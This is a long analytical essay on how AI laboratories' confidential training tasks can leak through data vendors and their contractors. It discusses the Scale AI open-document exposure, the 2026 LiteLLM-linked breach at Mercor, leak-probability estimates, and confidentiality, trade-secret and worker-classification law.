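Workers who can't get an answer from the vendor ask each other. In November 2025 Mercor ended a Meta project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos, then invited them to do the same job under the name Nova for $16 an hour instead of $21. It had deleted the help room and all but two of the other Slack channels and switched off direct messages, and there were no team leads to answer questions. Some workers complained on Mercor's official Reddit forum, where the company's moderators deleted the complaints, and two unofficial forums appeared.

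A reporter for Tech Policy Press joined groups where Brazilian data workers look for support and instructions for their tasks, even though the training materials are confidential. A rival's employee could presumably do the same, and the members of a private group would have no obvious way to tell.

Most of what travels this way is fragmentary. *I Work in Hollywood*, the full version of Fowler's essay, quotes a comment in an unofficial Facebook group for Writers Guild of America members saying that Mercor was paying writers $150 an hour. A competitor could learn as much from a job advertisement. By reading hundreds of posts, it might also work out when large projects start and stop, and which instructions confuse people. Workers try to limit even this. Dzieza found that they gave codenamed projects a second codename in public, so that a project called Raven became Poe. That one is easy to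 decode because Poe wrote "The Raven", but the practice shows that the workers were worried.

### Shared and rented accounts

Some of the people doing the work have never passed a vendor's checks. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them, but sellers kept offering "verified" accounts on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. The training companies ban account resale and say they have safeguards against it.

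Whoever buys a working account can see everything its owner could, including the instructions for current projects. The buyer hasn't signed a confidentiality agreement, and the vendor's records show one ordinary worker. Anyone who wanted to read a laboratory's tasks could rent an account cheaply, without persuading a contractor to steal anything. There is no public evidence that a rival has tried this, and most buyers presumably want the pay that a European account brings. The trade still threatens secrecy because it gives access to people the vendor doesn't know about.

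### Interviews, recruiters and the next job

A rival could pay a contractor to talk for an hour, much as investment funds pay former employees of companies they are studying. Nobody has documented such a call about training tasks, but press interviews show that contractors will describe their work to strangers in detail. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, seven Outlier workers describe searching other people's Instagram and Facebook accounts and tagging people with their names, locations and friends. They had to find data that no other worker had uploaded. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist, told Nieman Lab under her own name that she uses a rubric to rate answers in anonymized chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT. If a user wants a cover letter, she checks that it includes the experience the job description asks for.

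These accounts identify products and skills but don't reproduce a full rubric. Someone from a laboratory would ask more specific questions, such as how many criteria each rubric had and which answers the client kept sending back. The vendor would have no record of the conversation unless the contractor or the questioner told it.

A job interview creates a milder version of the same temptation. One Mercor agreement lets contractors say little more than that they provided expertise in some field "to improve models for a top AI lab". Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this silence keeps pay down, because people can't demand what they are worth if they can't prove what they have done. An applicant who wants to show that she is good at rubrics has a strong reason to describe one. How often this happens is unknown.

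Contractors can take remembered skill to another vendor without disclosing anything. Many sign up with several vendors, and they can move quickly between projects, as Fowler did when she worked on seven in three months. She is unlikely to remember 200 criteria word for word, but she may well remember that a criterion with two requirements confuses the grading model, or that reviewers reject rubrics that reward length. No log would record her using that knowledge at the next vendor. The law treats remembered skill differently from a copied file, as a later section explains. Its commercial value is hard to judge because nobody has compared the work of contractors who have moved between vendors with that of beginners.

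### Pay cuts, sudden endings and fear

Research on insider threats commonly treats money trouble, a grievance against the employer and sudden dismissal as stressors. They raise the risk that someone with other reasons to do harm will act, but most people who experience them harm nobody. Contractors often face these stressors. Nova cut pay by 24%, and Wilkins reports in the Futurism article *Short Changed* that AI companies like Mercor are scrapping thousands of contracts to restart the work at much lower rates. Workers on Surge AI's platform call logging in to find no tasks "the dash of death". One worker learned he had lost his job there when he found that his dashboard was empty and the support button no longer worked.

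People whom a company treats this way probably feel little loyalty to it. They also have few colleagues who know them well enough to tell that they are resentful, as people in an office might. However, abrupt dismissal gave Fowler no notice period in which to copy files, whereas an employee who resigns may have weeks.

Fear discourages contractors from disclosing what they know, because they depend on the vendor for their next project. The double codenames show how seriously some of them take the rules. Most of the people Dzieza interviewed seem to have withheld their names out of fear, but they still talked to him. People who had decided to stay silent wouldn't appear in his article.

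The retail expert was trying to keep her job and doesn't seem to have wanted revenge. Chris, a former television producer, also switched off the monitoring software, so that he could read instructions while off the clock and work faster. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that time pressure explains careless leaks better than resentment does. Giving people enough time for each task might prevent more leaks than another warning about confidentiality.

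### What the number of people implies

Even if each contractor is very unlikely to disclose anything, a large project can still be likely to leak. Let *p* be the chance that one person makes a disclosure in a year, and *n* the number of people with access. If people act independently, the formula for pass@16 applies, with people in place of attempts:

chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

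If *p* is one in ten thousand, the chance is about 0.5% for a team of 50 and 39% for a project of 5,000.

That value of *p* is only an illustration. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper in the journal PLOS ONE, tried to estimate the real figure from three secrets that came out. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cancer cure would involve too many people to stay secret. He first calculated the chance φ that at least one of *N* people leaks within a year, then treated φ as a constant yearly rate of leaks. The chance of exposure within *t* years is then

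*L* = 1 − e^(−φ*t*), where φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for *p*. For the PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed while working as a contractor, he used 30,000 people and six years and got about 4 in a million. He got almost the same result for the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis, using 6,700 people and 25 years. For a scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the FBI, he used 500 people and six years and got 245 in a million.

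The table applies his lowest and highest estimates and the illustrative value to a small team, a project the size of Nova, and everyone who works for Mercor in a typical week. It uses the simple formula for a single year.

| Chance per person per year | 50 people | 5,000 people | 30,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000409 (lowest estimate, Grimes) | 0.02% | 2% | 12% |
| 0.0001 (illustration) | 0.5% | 39% | 95% |
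| 0.000245 (highest estimate, Grimes) | 1.2% | 71% | 99.9% |

For a project of 5,000, the answer ranges from 2% to 71%, and the estimates behind that range are weak. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that 30,000 was the entire staff of the National Security Agency, while PRISM may have involved only hundreds of people or even tens. If 300 people knew, Grimes's method gives a *p* a hundred times higher. Grimes chose large headcounts to get a lower bound on *p*, but he could only use secrets that had come out. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that no one can count the secrets people have kept, so we can't use the exposed ones to estimate how often secrets fail. Leaving out successful secrets makes *p* too high and overestimating the number of insiders makes it too low, and we can't tell which error is larger.

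The comparison with contractors is loose. Robbins notes that secrecy is part of the job in the security services and that breaking it can have serious consequences. Someone who works six hours a week for a vendor has much less to lose. Grimes also counted only leaks that exposed the whole secret to the public, whereas a laboratory can be harmed when one person privately tells one competitor. Both differences suggest a higher *p* for contractors, at least for minor disclosures.

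In his formula, φ can't be greater than 1, so the chance of exposure takes about three years to reach 95% even if everyone on Earth knows the secret. A reader of the journal found a more serious mistake. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) showed that the curves for the chance of having been exposed go down when conspirators die off, even though an exposed secret can't become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced φ*t* with the sum of the changing yearly rates over time. His main conclusions didn't change because they assumed a constant number of people.

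The correction matters for vendors because their workers turn over constantly, and people who leave a project still know what they saw. Suppose a project always has 5,000 workers but replaces all of them every year. After three years, 15,000 people have had access. With *p* at 0.0001, the chance of at least one disclosure over the three years is 95%, compared with 78% if the same 5,000 had stayed. This assumes that former contractors are as likely to talk as current ones and that the old tasks are still worth keeping secret. The second assumption is often untrue after a year or two.

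It is also doubtful that people leak independently of one another, although a later version of the model, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, still assumes they do. A pay cut like Nova's gives thousands of people the same grievance on the same day, which makes leaks cluster. Suppose nine projects in ten carry no risk, and on the tenth everyone's *p* rises to 0.001, so the average is still 0.0001. With 5,000 people on each project, the chance that a randomly chosen project leaks falls from 39% to about 10%, but the risky project is almost certain to leak, and would do so about five times on average.

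Differences between people matter less. If 4,950 of the 5,000 would never disclose anything and the other 50 each have a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one disclosure is still about 39%. The difference matters in practice only if the vendor can identify those 50.

The formula also counts every disclosure equally, so the result depends on what counts as a disclosure. If pasting a prompt into ChatGPT counts, and if the 8% that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific applied to expert contractors, a team of 50 would have a 98% chance of at least one disclosure. *p* could be thousands of times smaller for the theft of a complete set of tasks, but a single theft could harm the laboratory more than all the pasted prompts together.

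## Two large exposures at vendors: Scale AI in 2025 and Mercor in 2026

A vendor holds the work of thousands of contractors, often for several competing laboratories, so a failure in its systems can release much more at once than a contractor could steal through her own login. Two such failures have become public. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had left clients' project files open to anyone with the link, and in March 2026 hackers got into Mercor's systems.

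### Scale AI's open documents

Scale AI ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI partly through Google Docs. According to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025), Business Insider's reporters read thousands of pages in 85 of these documents. Some were marked confidential, and any visitor could edit some of them. Contractors told the reporters the system was "incredibly janky".

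Scale probably used open links for convenience. Its spreadsheets listed contractors by their personal Gmail addresses, which suggests that many of them worked from accounts Scale didn't control. Managers would otherwise have had to keep an access list for each document and update it whenever someone joined or left. An open link doesn't need a list, but people who have left can still use it.

The Google material included at least seven confidential instruction manuals. They described specific problems with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, such as difficulty with complex questions, and explained how contractors should address them. Scale had tried to disguise its clients, but some files still carried Google's branding. The xAI documents described at least ten projects, including Project Xylophone, a set of 700 prompts for improving a chatbot's conversation on many topics. Meta's files contained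 labelled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak and standards for how expressive the voice should be.

A rival could have used each of these differently. Anyone who tried Bard could see that it struggled with complex questions, but the manuals also showed which failures Google was paying to fix and what it had asked people to write in response. A competitor could run all 700 of xAI's prompts through its own model and look for weak answers, though the prompts alone don't show which answers xAI would have rewarded. Meta's standards might have been the hardest to work out from the finished product, because they put into words how lively a synthetic voice should sound. With labelled clips as examples, another company could have taught its own reviewers to apply something similar.

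Some of the manuals were probably more than a year out of date when the reporters read them, because they used the name Bard, which Google dropped in February 2024. But the links may already have been open when the manuals were new. Anyone with a link could open the document without signing in, so Scale couldn't have drawn up a full list of who had seen it. A competitor might have been reading the manuals for a year, or the reporters might have been the first people outside the projects to read them.

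The files on Scale's own workers may have stayed useful longer. Spreadsheets listed contractors' email addresses with labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Others recorded pay disputes and the names of people Scale had "mistakenly banned". A rival that wanted to question contractors about their projects, or hire them, could have used these files to find the most skilled people and those with a grievance.

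Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems. That stops outsiders from opening the documents through public links, but contractors who used the same links to read their manuals would also have lost access until someone gave each of them permission. They couldn't have done much useful work without the current instructions.

It is hard to tell whether Scale lost any customers because of the exposure. Ticong cites a Reuters report that Google and Microsoft were backing away from Scale, though neither company had confirmed it, and says that OpenAI had been reducing its work with Scale for months. Meta had just invested $14.3 billion in Scale, which gave Meta's competitors enough reason to leave even without the exposure.

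### How hackers reached Mercor

Attackers reached Mercor through software that the company had installed. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* traces the attack to 19 March 2026, when someone used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems. LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to more than a hundred language models, used Trivy. LiteLLM's team believes the attackers got into a LiteLLM maintainer's account through Trivy. On 24 March, the attackers used that account to upload two malicious versions of the library to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages.

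The two versions stayed online for about 40 minutes, according to a SecurityWeek report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). LiteLLM is downloaded nearly 95 million times a month, or about 88,000 times every 40 minutes on average. Many of those downloads would have been of an older, safe version, but even a small fraction would have reached many companies.

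The malicious code searched the computer for passwords and access keys, including those for cloud accounts and databases, and sent them to the attackers. In one of the two versions, the code ran whenever Python started, even if the program in use did not use LiteLLM. Customers who installed LiteLLM through its official Docker image, a ready-made package with fixed versions of its components, were not affected.

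Deleting the bad versions from PyPI didn't cancel the stolen keys. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts posted on the Massachusetts state website, says the intruder had access from 24 to 30 March and confirms that they downloaded data. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but by these dates the intruder could have been inside some of its systems for almost a week.

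Researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP. A different gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to have Mercor's data and posted samples. Fortune reported that it isn't clear how Lapsus$ got the data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*), but researchers at the security firm Wiz believed the two groups had begun working together. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack. It was the first to publicly acknowledge being hit by the wider campaign, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats.

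### What the hackers took

Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, though accounts of its claim differ. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, put it at hundreds of gigabytes. The law firm Hausfeld's page on the case, *Mercor Data Breach*, repeats a breakdown from one of the lawsuits: about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal systems data, and 211 gigabytes of candidate records. The total is about 4.15 terabytes, 72% of it videos and identity documents.

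The lawsuit takes these figures from press reports, which got them from the hackers, so it is not independent evidence for them. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) treats the four terabytes as Mercor's own finding, but Mercor has never confirmed a volume.

Even a reliable total wouldn't show how much the laboratories lost, because video takes up far more space than text. If a prompt and its rubric together need ten kilobytes, then 50,000 tasks, which Foody gave as a possible monthly order from one laboratory, fit into half a gigabyte. The claimed total would have looked the same whether the hackers had all of those tasks or none of them.

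The evidence that client material was exposed is much weaker than the headlines suggest. Nolan called the reports of exposed client datasets and secret projects unconfirmed. The Next Web, drawing on a WIRED article, said the breach may have exposed material including data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies, but gave no examples. The samples Lapsus$ posted appeared to contain Slack data, internal ticketing records and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

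The Slack data is the most interesting part of that sample because messages from a project channel could contain what a finished task package leaves out, such as why a reviewer rejected the first three versions of a question. TechInformed points out that Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable and Notion among the tools for its projects. But people also use Slack for messages unrelated to building tasks, such as payroll queries, and no public description of the sample identifies which channels it came from.

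Mercor finished its investigation in June, with help from the security firms Mandiant and Latacora. In its summary, Mercor (2026) said that the effect on customer information was "very limited" because many customers run their projects on their own platforms. This is plausible, since OpenAI, for example, has a private platform called Feather. But Mercor said "many" customers, not all, so some may have had tasks on Mercor's systems. Mercor also has an incentive to play down the damage, and it gave its detailed findings only to the customers concerned, so the laboratories know much more about what they lost than the public does.

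Bindley (2026), in *USA*, an excerpt from her Wall Street Journal article, counted at least seven class actions over the breach by late April. The plaintiffs allege that it exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. The screenshots, which Mercor's explanation doesn't cover, would be the worst of these for the laboratories. If Mercor's monitoring software captures the screen while a contractor writes a rubric on a client's platform, Mercor gets a copy of text that the client had deliberately kept on its own servers. Nobody has shown that the intruder obtained such screenshots. Mercor told the Journal that the claims were speculative and that it complies with all relevant laws, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

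These cases may never establish what happened to the laboratories' material, because the plaintiffs are suing mainly over their own data, and a court could decide whether Mercor owes them money without considering the rubrics. Lisa Gill, who filed one of the first complaints on 1 April, alleges that poor security left more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft. Mercor says that only a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. Both statements could be true, since 40,000 is about 0.8% of five million. No court appears to have ruled on the claims so far.

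According to Bindley, plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of training clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. For example, if a banker bases a task on a former employer's files, the employer's confidential information goes to an AI lab.

### How Mercor's clients reacted

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and a spokesman confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI let its projects continue while it looked into whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. Anthropic declined to comment.

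Meta's decision to pause work with the vendor is weak evidence that much leaked, although The Next Web argues that a company pauses a vendor only when the risk to its methods outweighs the drawbacks of stopping. A cautious customer might pause because it doesn't yet know what it has lost, and Meta could wait more easily than others because it could fall back on Scale AI. OpenAI's decision to carry on is equally weak evidence that little leaked, since OpenAI may have had more of its work on its own platform or fewer alternatives.

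Accounts of what Meta did next conflict. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, written after Mercor's June summary, reports that Meta has ended its work with Mercor following a security review. Mercor claimed in that summary that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. Meta can't have been increasing its work while its pause continued. Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab, or Meta may have resumed work for a while and then left. Teiss doesn't quote Meta, so its report needs confirmation.

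Mercor's customers as a whole kept buying, and its revenue for the first half of 2026 was reportedly higher than for all of 2025. Some laboratories may have read Mercor's private findings and concluded that they had lost little. Others may have been worried but unable to find hundreds of specialists, such as tax lawyers, elsewhere as quickly as they needed them.

### Why public cases cannot rank the risks

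Reporters read the laboratories' material in Scale's open documents, so the contents are known, but nobody knows whether a rival took any of it. Data was certainly stolen from Mercor, though it is unclear whether it included anything a rival laboratory would want. In both cases, the weak point was that the vendor stored several competing laboratories' material together, which put them all at risk at once.

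No public account of either case accuses a contractor of stealing the material. Contractors did talk to Business Insider about Scale's system, and one of them may have passed on the links. Telling a reporter about a security lapse is a disclosure, but hardly comparable to selling a laboratory's rubrics to its competitor. No such sale by an expert contractor has come to light.

Thefts and exposures of vendors' data become public in ways that leaks by individual people do not, so these two cases don't show that laboratories can worry only about their vendors' servers. Lapsus$ had to advertise the theft to put pressure on Mercor and attract bidders for the data. Data breach laws require companies to notify people whose personal information has been stolen. Reporters could check the Scale story by opening the links. Nothing similar happens when a contractor describes a rubric to her next employer.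 Even a vendor that catches someone copying files has little reason to announce it, since the news would alarm its customers.

A made-up example shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose that half of all serious exposures at vendors become public, but only one in a thousand quiet disclosures by contractors does. Two public exposures would then suggest about four in total. With 1,000 quiet disclosures, the chance that none became public would be 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. With 3,000, it would still be 5%. A record of two vendor exposures and no contractor caught selling secrets is therefore compatible with anything from no quiet disclosures to thousands. The real rates of discovery are unknown, and so is the damage from a typical case, which matters at least as much as the count.

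The record of vendor exposures is probably incomplete too. Mercor had to notify its experts because the intruder had downloaded their personal information. If he had taken only prompts and scoring code, personal data laws would not have required Mercor to notify anyone, though it would presumably have told its clients. Scale's documents were open for an unknown time before anyone reported the exposure, and another vendor may have similar documents open now.

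The two risks also overlap. Nolan notes that Lapsus$ is better known for tricking people out of their passwords than for planting code in software libraries. A vendor with tens of thousands of contractors gives the gang many people to try. Whether a stolen password gives access to one project or the whole data store depends on how the vendor has set up its systems. A leak from the vendor, like Scale's spreadsheets, could also tell an outsider exactly which contractors to approach.

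## What confidentiality agreements can and cannot do

Experts normally sign a confidentiality agreement before they see a vendor's project. The vendor can dismiss or sue an expert who breaks the agreement, and the laboratory can cite it as evidence that it tried to protect its tasks. How well the agreement protects the tasks depends on its wording, trade secret law and whether anyone discovers a breach.

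### What contractors promise

The Mercor agreement mentioned earlier lets contractors describe their work only in broad generalities. Dzieza reports that if they discover who the client is, they may not tell anyone, even colleagues on the same project. Mercor's *On LinkedIn and Professional Networks* allows slightly more detail. A contractor may write that she made up coding problems that models couldn't solve and then wrote the responses the models should have given. She may not share screenshots or examples, or reuse the work elsewhere, but she may use "the skills you have developed in other parts of your life".

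Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid contributors to download or print project materials, email them to themselves or save them on a personal device. Contributors also may not discuss a project or keep records of its materials outside the approved channels. Read literally, the rule about records forbids a private notebook listing the questions a model got wrong.

None of these documents gives an end date for the duty. The answer may be in Mercor's full contract, the Confidential Information and Inventions Assignment Agreement, which Mercor doesn't appear to publish. Mercor lets people read it before they sign, but won't change any clause for an individual.

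The laboratory has a separate contract with the vendor. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) sets out standard terms for its suppliers, including those that provide crowd work. Anthropic owns whatever the supplier makes for it and treats the finished work as its own confidential information. The duty of confidentiality continues indefinitely after the contract ends. The vendor may share the information only with people who need it and have accepted the same duties, and may not give it to another provider of language models without Anthropic's consent. If the retail expert who pasted her prompt into Copilot and ChatGPT had been working under these terms, she would have put her vendor in breach. A large vendor may have negotiated different terms.

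Usually only the parties to a contract can sue for breach. A Mercor contractor's agreement is with Mercor, so a laboratory that wanted to enforce it would have to show that the agreement was meant to benefit the laboratory. Suing the vendor is easier. Anthropic's terms, for example, make the vendor responsible for what its workers do. The terms generally cap each side's liability at the amount Anthropic pays under the contract, but the cap doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality. So a vendor that had earned $2 million could owe much more than that if one contractor disclosed confidential information.

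The vendor could try to recover the money from that person. Outlier's terms require contributors to cover its legal costs if their work leads to claims, including confidentiality claims, according to *Is Outlier AI a scam*, an article by DeleteMe, which sells data-removal services. But few people who write rubrics for a living could pay a laboratory's losses.

### When a rubric is a trade secret

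A laboratory can also sue under trade secret law, which doesn't require a contract with the defendant. Federal law, in 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3), treats information as a trade secret if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. The owner can sue a person who acquired the secret improperly, or who used or disclosed it while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from a breach of confidence.

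Thousands of unpublished rubrics, with a record of which ones the model fails, would probably meet the second condition. A single criterion requiring the correct liability figure probably wouldn't, because any competent lawyer would think of it. The rubrics Mercor has put on Hugging Face aren't secret. A set of rubrics that every current model passes may have lost its value, even if nobody outside the project has seen it.

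The first condition is the main legal reason to have an NDA. A laboratory that shows its instructions to 5,000 strangers needs evidence that it treated the instructions as secret and that each stranger knew this. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court stated that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. Signed agreements help prevent that loss, as do confidentiality markings on documents, to a lesser extent.

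An NDA may not be enough to protect information if the owner is careless in other ways. Even if every contractor on Scale's Google projects had signed one, anybody with the link could have opened the manuals. A rival accused of using the manuals would point to those links. Google could answer that it had required Scale to keep the documents confidential, and the court would have to decide whether a client's precautions are reasonable when its vendor ignores them. No court appears to have ruled on that question for training data.

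The law requires a laboratory to take reasonable precautions, but they don't have to succeed. It can therefore meet the test even if some of the thousands of people who signed its confidentiality agreements broke them. It can still sue, but a rival may already have read the rubrics.

### Skill that a contractor may keep

California law matters here because Mercor and Scale AI both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it restrains anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they can't bar someone from a new job merely because she would inevitably draw on what she knows. A California appeal court rejected that argument in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002).

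A company also cannot get around the rule by calling a ban on competition a confidentiality clause. Richard Brown had worked for TGS Management, a firm that used computer models to trade on small differences in securities prices. His contract defined confidential information so broadly that it included almost anything usable in securities trading, even knowledge he had before he joined. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), the California Court of Appeal held that these terms were void because they barred him from ever working in the field again.

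A vendor would have the same problem if its agreement covered everything a contractor learned about judging a model's answers. A clause limited to the project's prompts, criteria and instructions would be much safer. It is less certain how far Brown's case helps a true independent contractor. The California Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that judges must ask whether a restraint in a contract between businesses is reasonable. A psychiatrist who writes rubrics at weekends is not clearly an employee or a business.

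Mercor's help page lists non-compete and exclusivity clauses among the terms people can read before signing, but doesn't give their wording. In California, a ban on working for other vendors after the contract ends would probably be void. A ban during the project would more likely be enforceable, because *Techno Lite v. Emcod* (2020) upheld employees' promises not to compete with their employer while they worked there.

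European law makes a similar distinction. Under Article 1(3) of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, the directive gives no ground for limiting employees' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment". The article refers to employees, so a self-employed translator in Berlin would have to rely on national law or argue that she was in fact an employee.

Neither set of rules clearly separates secrets from skill. A useful test is whether a competent person could have learned the same thing without this client's project. Knowing that each criterion should test only one thing is skill, and Mercor and others have published similar advice. Knowing that a particular unreleased model misses dates in long email threads is information about one company's product, even if the contractor has never written it down.

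### Three lawyers leave the same project

Suppose three lawyers have written rubrics for one laboratory's contract-review project and now work for a vendor that serves a competitor.

The first expert downloaded a file of 200 rubrics before she left, and the vendor may have a log of the download. She broke her agreement by making the copy, whether or not the competitor ever uses it. If the rubrics qualify as a trade secret, taking them in breach of a duty of secrecy can also be misappropriation. The laboratory probably owns the copyright in the text as well, including the half she wrote herself if she assigned her rights when she joined.

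The second lawyer takes no files but rewrites the rubrics from memory. Working from memory isn't a general defence. In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a client list could remain a trade secret even though a former employee had memorized it. If the lawyer reproduces forty criteria with the same thresholds and exceptions, he is legally in much the same position as the first lawyer, except that copyright protects only the wording, not the legal points behind it. He has probably taken nothing secret if he remembers only that the model should check for an exception to a liability cap.

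His case is much harder to prove. Two lawyers who read the same contract will write overlapping criteria because the contract requires the same analysis. A shared mistake would be better evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. So would a shared arbitrary rule, such as passing a memo only if it gives the liability figure in its first two sentences.

The third lawyer has become good at the job. She can tell when a grading model will misread a criterion, and she writes in an hour what used to take her a morning. She is free to use that skill for the competitor, and an agreement barring this would probably be void in California. She could still get into trouble over one unusual instruction. If the first laboratory privately rewarded models for stopping to ask when a contract was incomplete, she might be disclosing a secret by recommending this to her new client. After a year of similar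 projects, she may not remember which client the instruction came from.

### Control makes contractors look like employees

A vendor could reduce some of these risks by requiring workers to serve one client at a time, keep fixed hours and use company laptops. But such rules would also help them argue that they are employees, who are owed a minimum wage, overtime pay and other benefits. NDAs alone don't create this problem, because independent consultants routinely sign them.

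California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. Mercor would have difficulty proving each of these. Its *Account Security and Conduct* describes software that takes several screenshots an hour while the timer is running, and requires contractors to do the work themselves. Freelancers, by contrast, can often choose their own tools and pay someone to help. Mercor also sells the training tasks its contractors make, though it could argue that its business is matching experts with clients. For licensed lawyers and doctors practising their professions, California uses an older test that weighs many factors, so a court would have to decide whether a lawyer who writes rubrics is practising law.

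Outlier tells workers to describe themselves only as independent contractors, but that label doesn't settle the question in court.

A laboratory's security demands can add to the vendor's difficulty. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) bars people whom a supplier assigns to OpenAI's work from doing similar work for another AI laboratory at the same time without OpenAI's written consent. The rules cover firms that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf, and don't specifically mention vendors of training data. If a vendor applied this restriction to someone who worked six hours a week, she would have to turn down other clients, and her lawyer could cite that as evidence that she had no independent business. The restriction would also end with her assignment, so she could start work for a rival the next day.

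By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months, following similar suits against Surge AI and Scale AI, Dzieza reported. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of exercising "extraordinary control" over people they wrongly treat as independent contractors. In July, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) reported another proposed class action in California, on behalf of thousands of college students and others. Scale was settling by March. None of the other cases appears to have produced a final ruling on whether the workers are employees, and a settlement would leave that undecided.

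The plaintiffs argue that this is an entirely new kind of work, which the company teaches and which people can do only on its platform. A vendor that claimed its rubric-writing methods as trade secrets would come close to agreeing. But if it argues that its contractors are independent professionals who brought their own expertise, it weakens any later claim that the expertise belongs to the vendor or its client.

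Anthropic passes much of this risk to its suppliers, who must cover its costs if a worker claims that Anthropic was a joint employer. This duty doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from following Anthropic's written instructions, so a supplier might argue that those instructions required the strict security rules behind the claim.

### Catching and suing a contractor

A company can't enforce a confidentiality agreement until it learns of a breach. According to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025), Scale's suit alleges that a former employee, Eugene Ling, saved more than 100 files to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor. If that is true, Scale can show a court file names and dates, but it would have no such record if a contractor described a rubric in a phone call.

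A company that can name the former employee it suspects of taking secrets will still find it hard to win a case against his new employer. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025 over trade secrets that former employees had allegedly taken. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight people who left for OpenAI at around the same time (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). xAI revised its complaint to focus on a senior engineer, Xuechen Li, but Lin dismissed that version for good in June. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything about xAI's chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so.

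Lin also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Vendors routinely ask applicants about past work. In Ars Technica's *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*, commercial litigator Sarah Tishler said xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets, and that "even downloaded files are not enough on their own".

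These are one trial judge's decisions on one set of allegations, so other courts may differ. But a case about training tasks could be even harder. A contractor might give the rubric to a second vendor, which sells a revised version to a second laboratory. That laboratory could truthfully say that it bought a task from a supplier and had never heard of the contractor.

Suing the contractor avoids that problem, but she may have little money. *Mercor Talent Marketplace*, a collection of Mercor's job listings from May 2026, includes one for corporate lawyers at $85 to $120 an hour for at least 20 hours a week, or $1,700 to $2,400 a week at the minimum hours. Someone earning $2,000 a week would need almost five years' gross pay to cover a $500,000 judgment. The laboratory might still sue to get its files back or to warn others.

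Collecting from someone abroad is harder. The federal trade secret law can apply to conduct outside the United States if the offender is American or took a step toward the theft while in the United States. But a laboratory that won would still have to persuade a court in the contractor's country to recognize the judgment. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad because most countries have joined a treaty on recognizing them. DeleteMe reports that Outlier's terms send all disputes with American users to arbitration, and HumanSignal's *Terms of Use* require annotators to arbitrate most claims against that company. Arbitration is usually private, so the lack of public judgments against contractors doesn't prove that vendors never pursue them.

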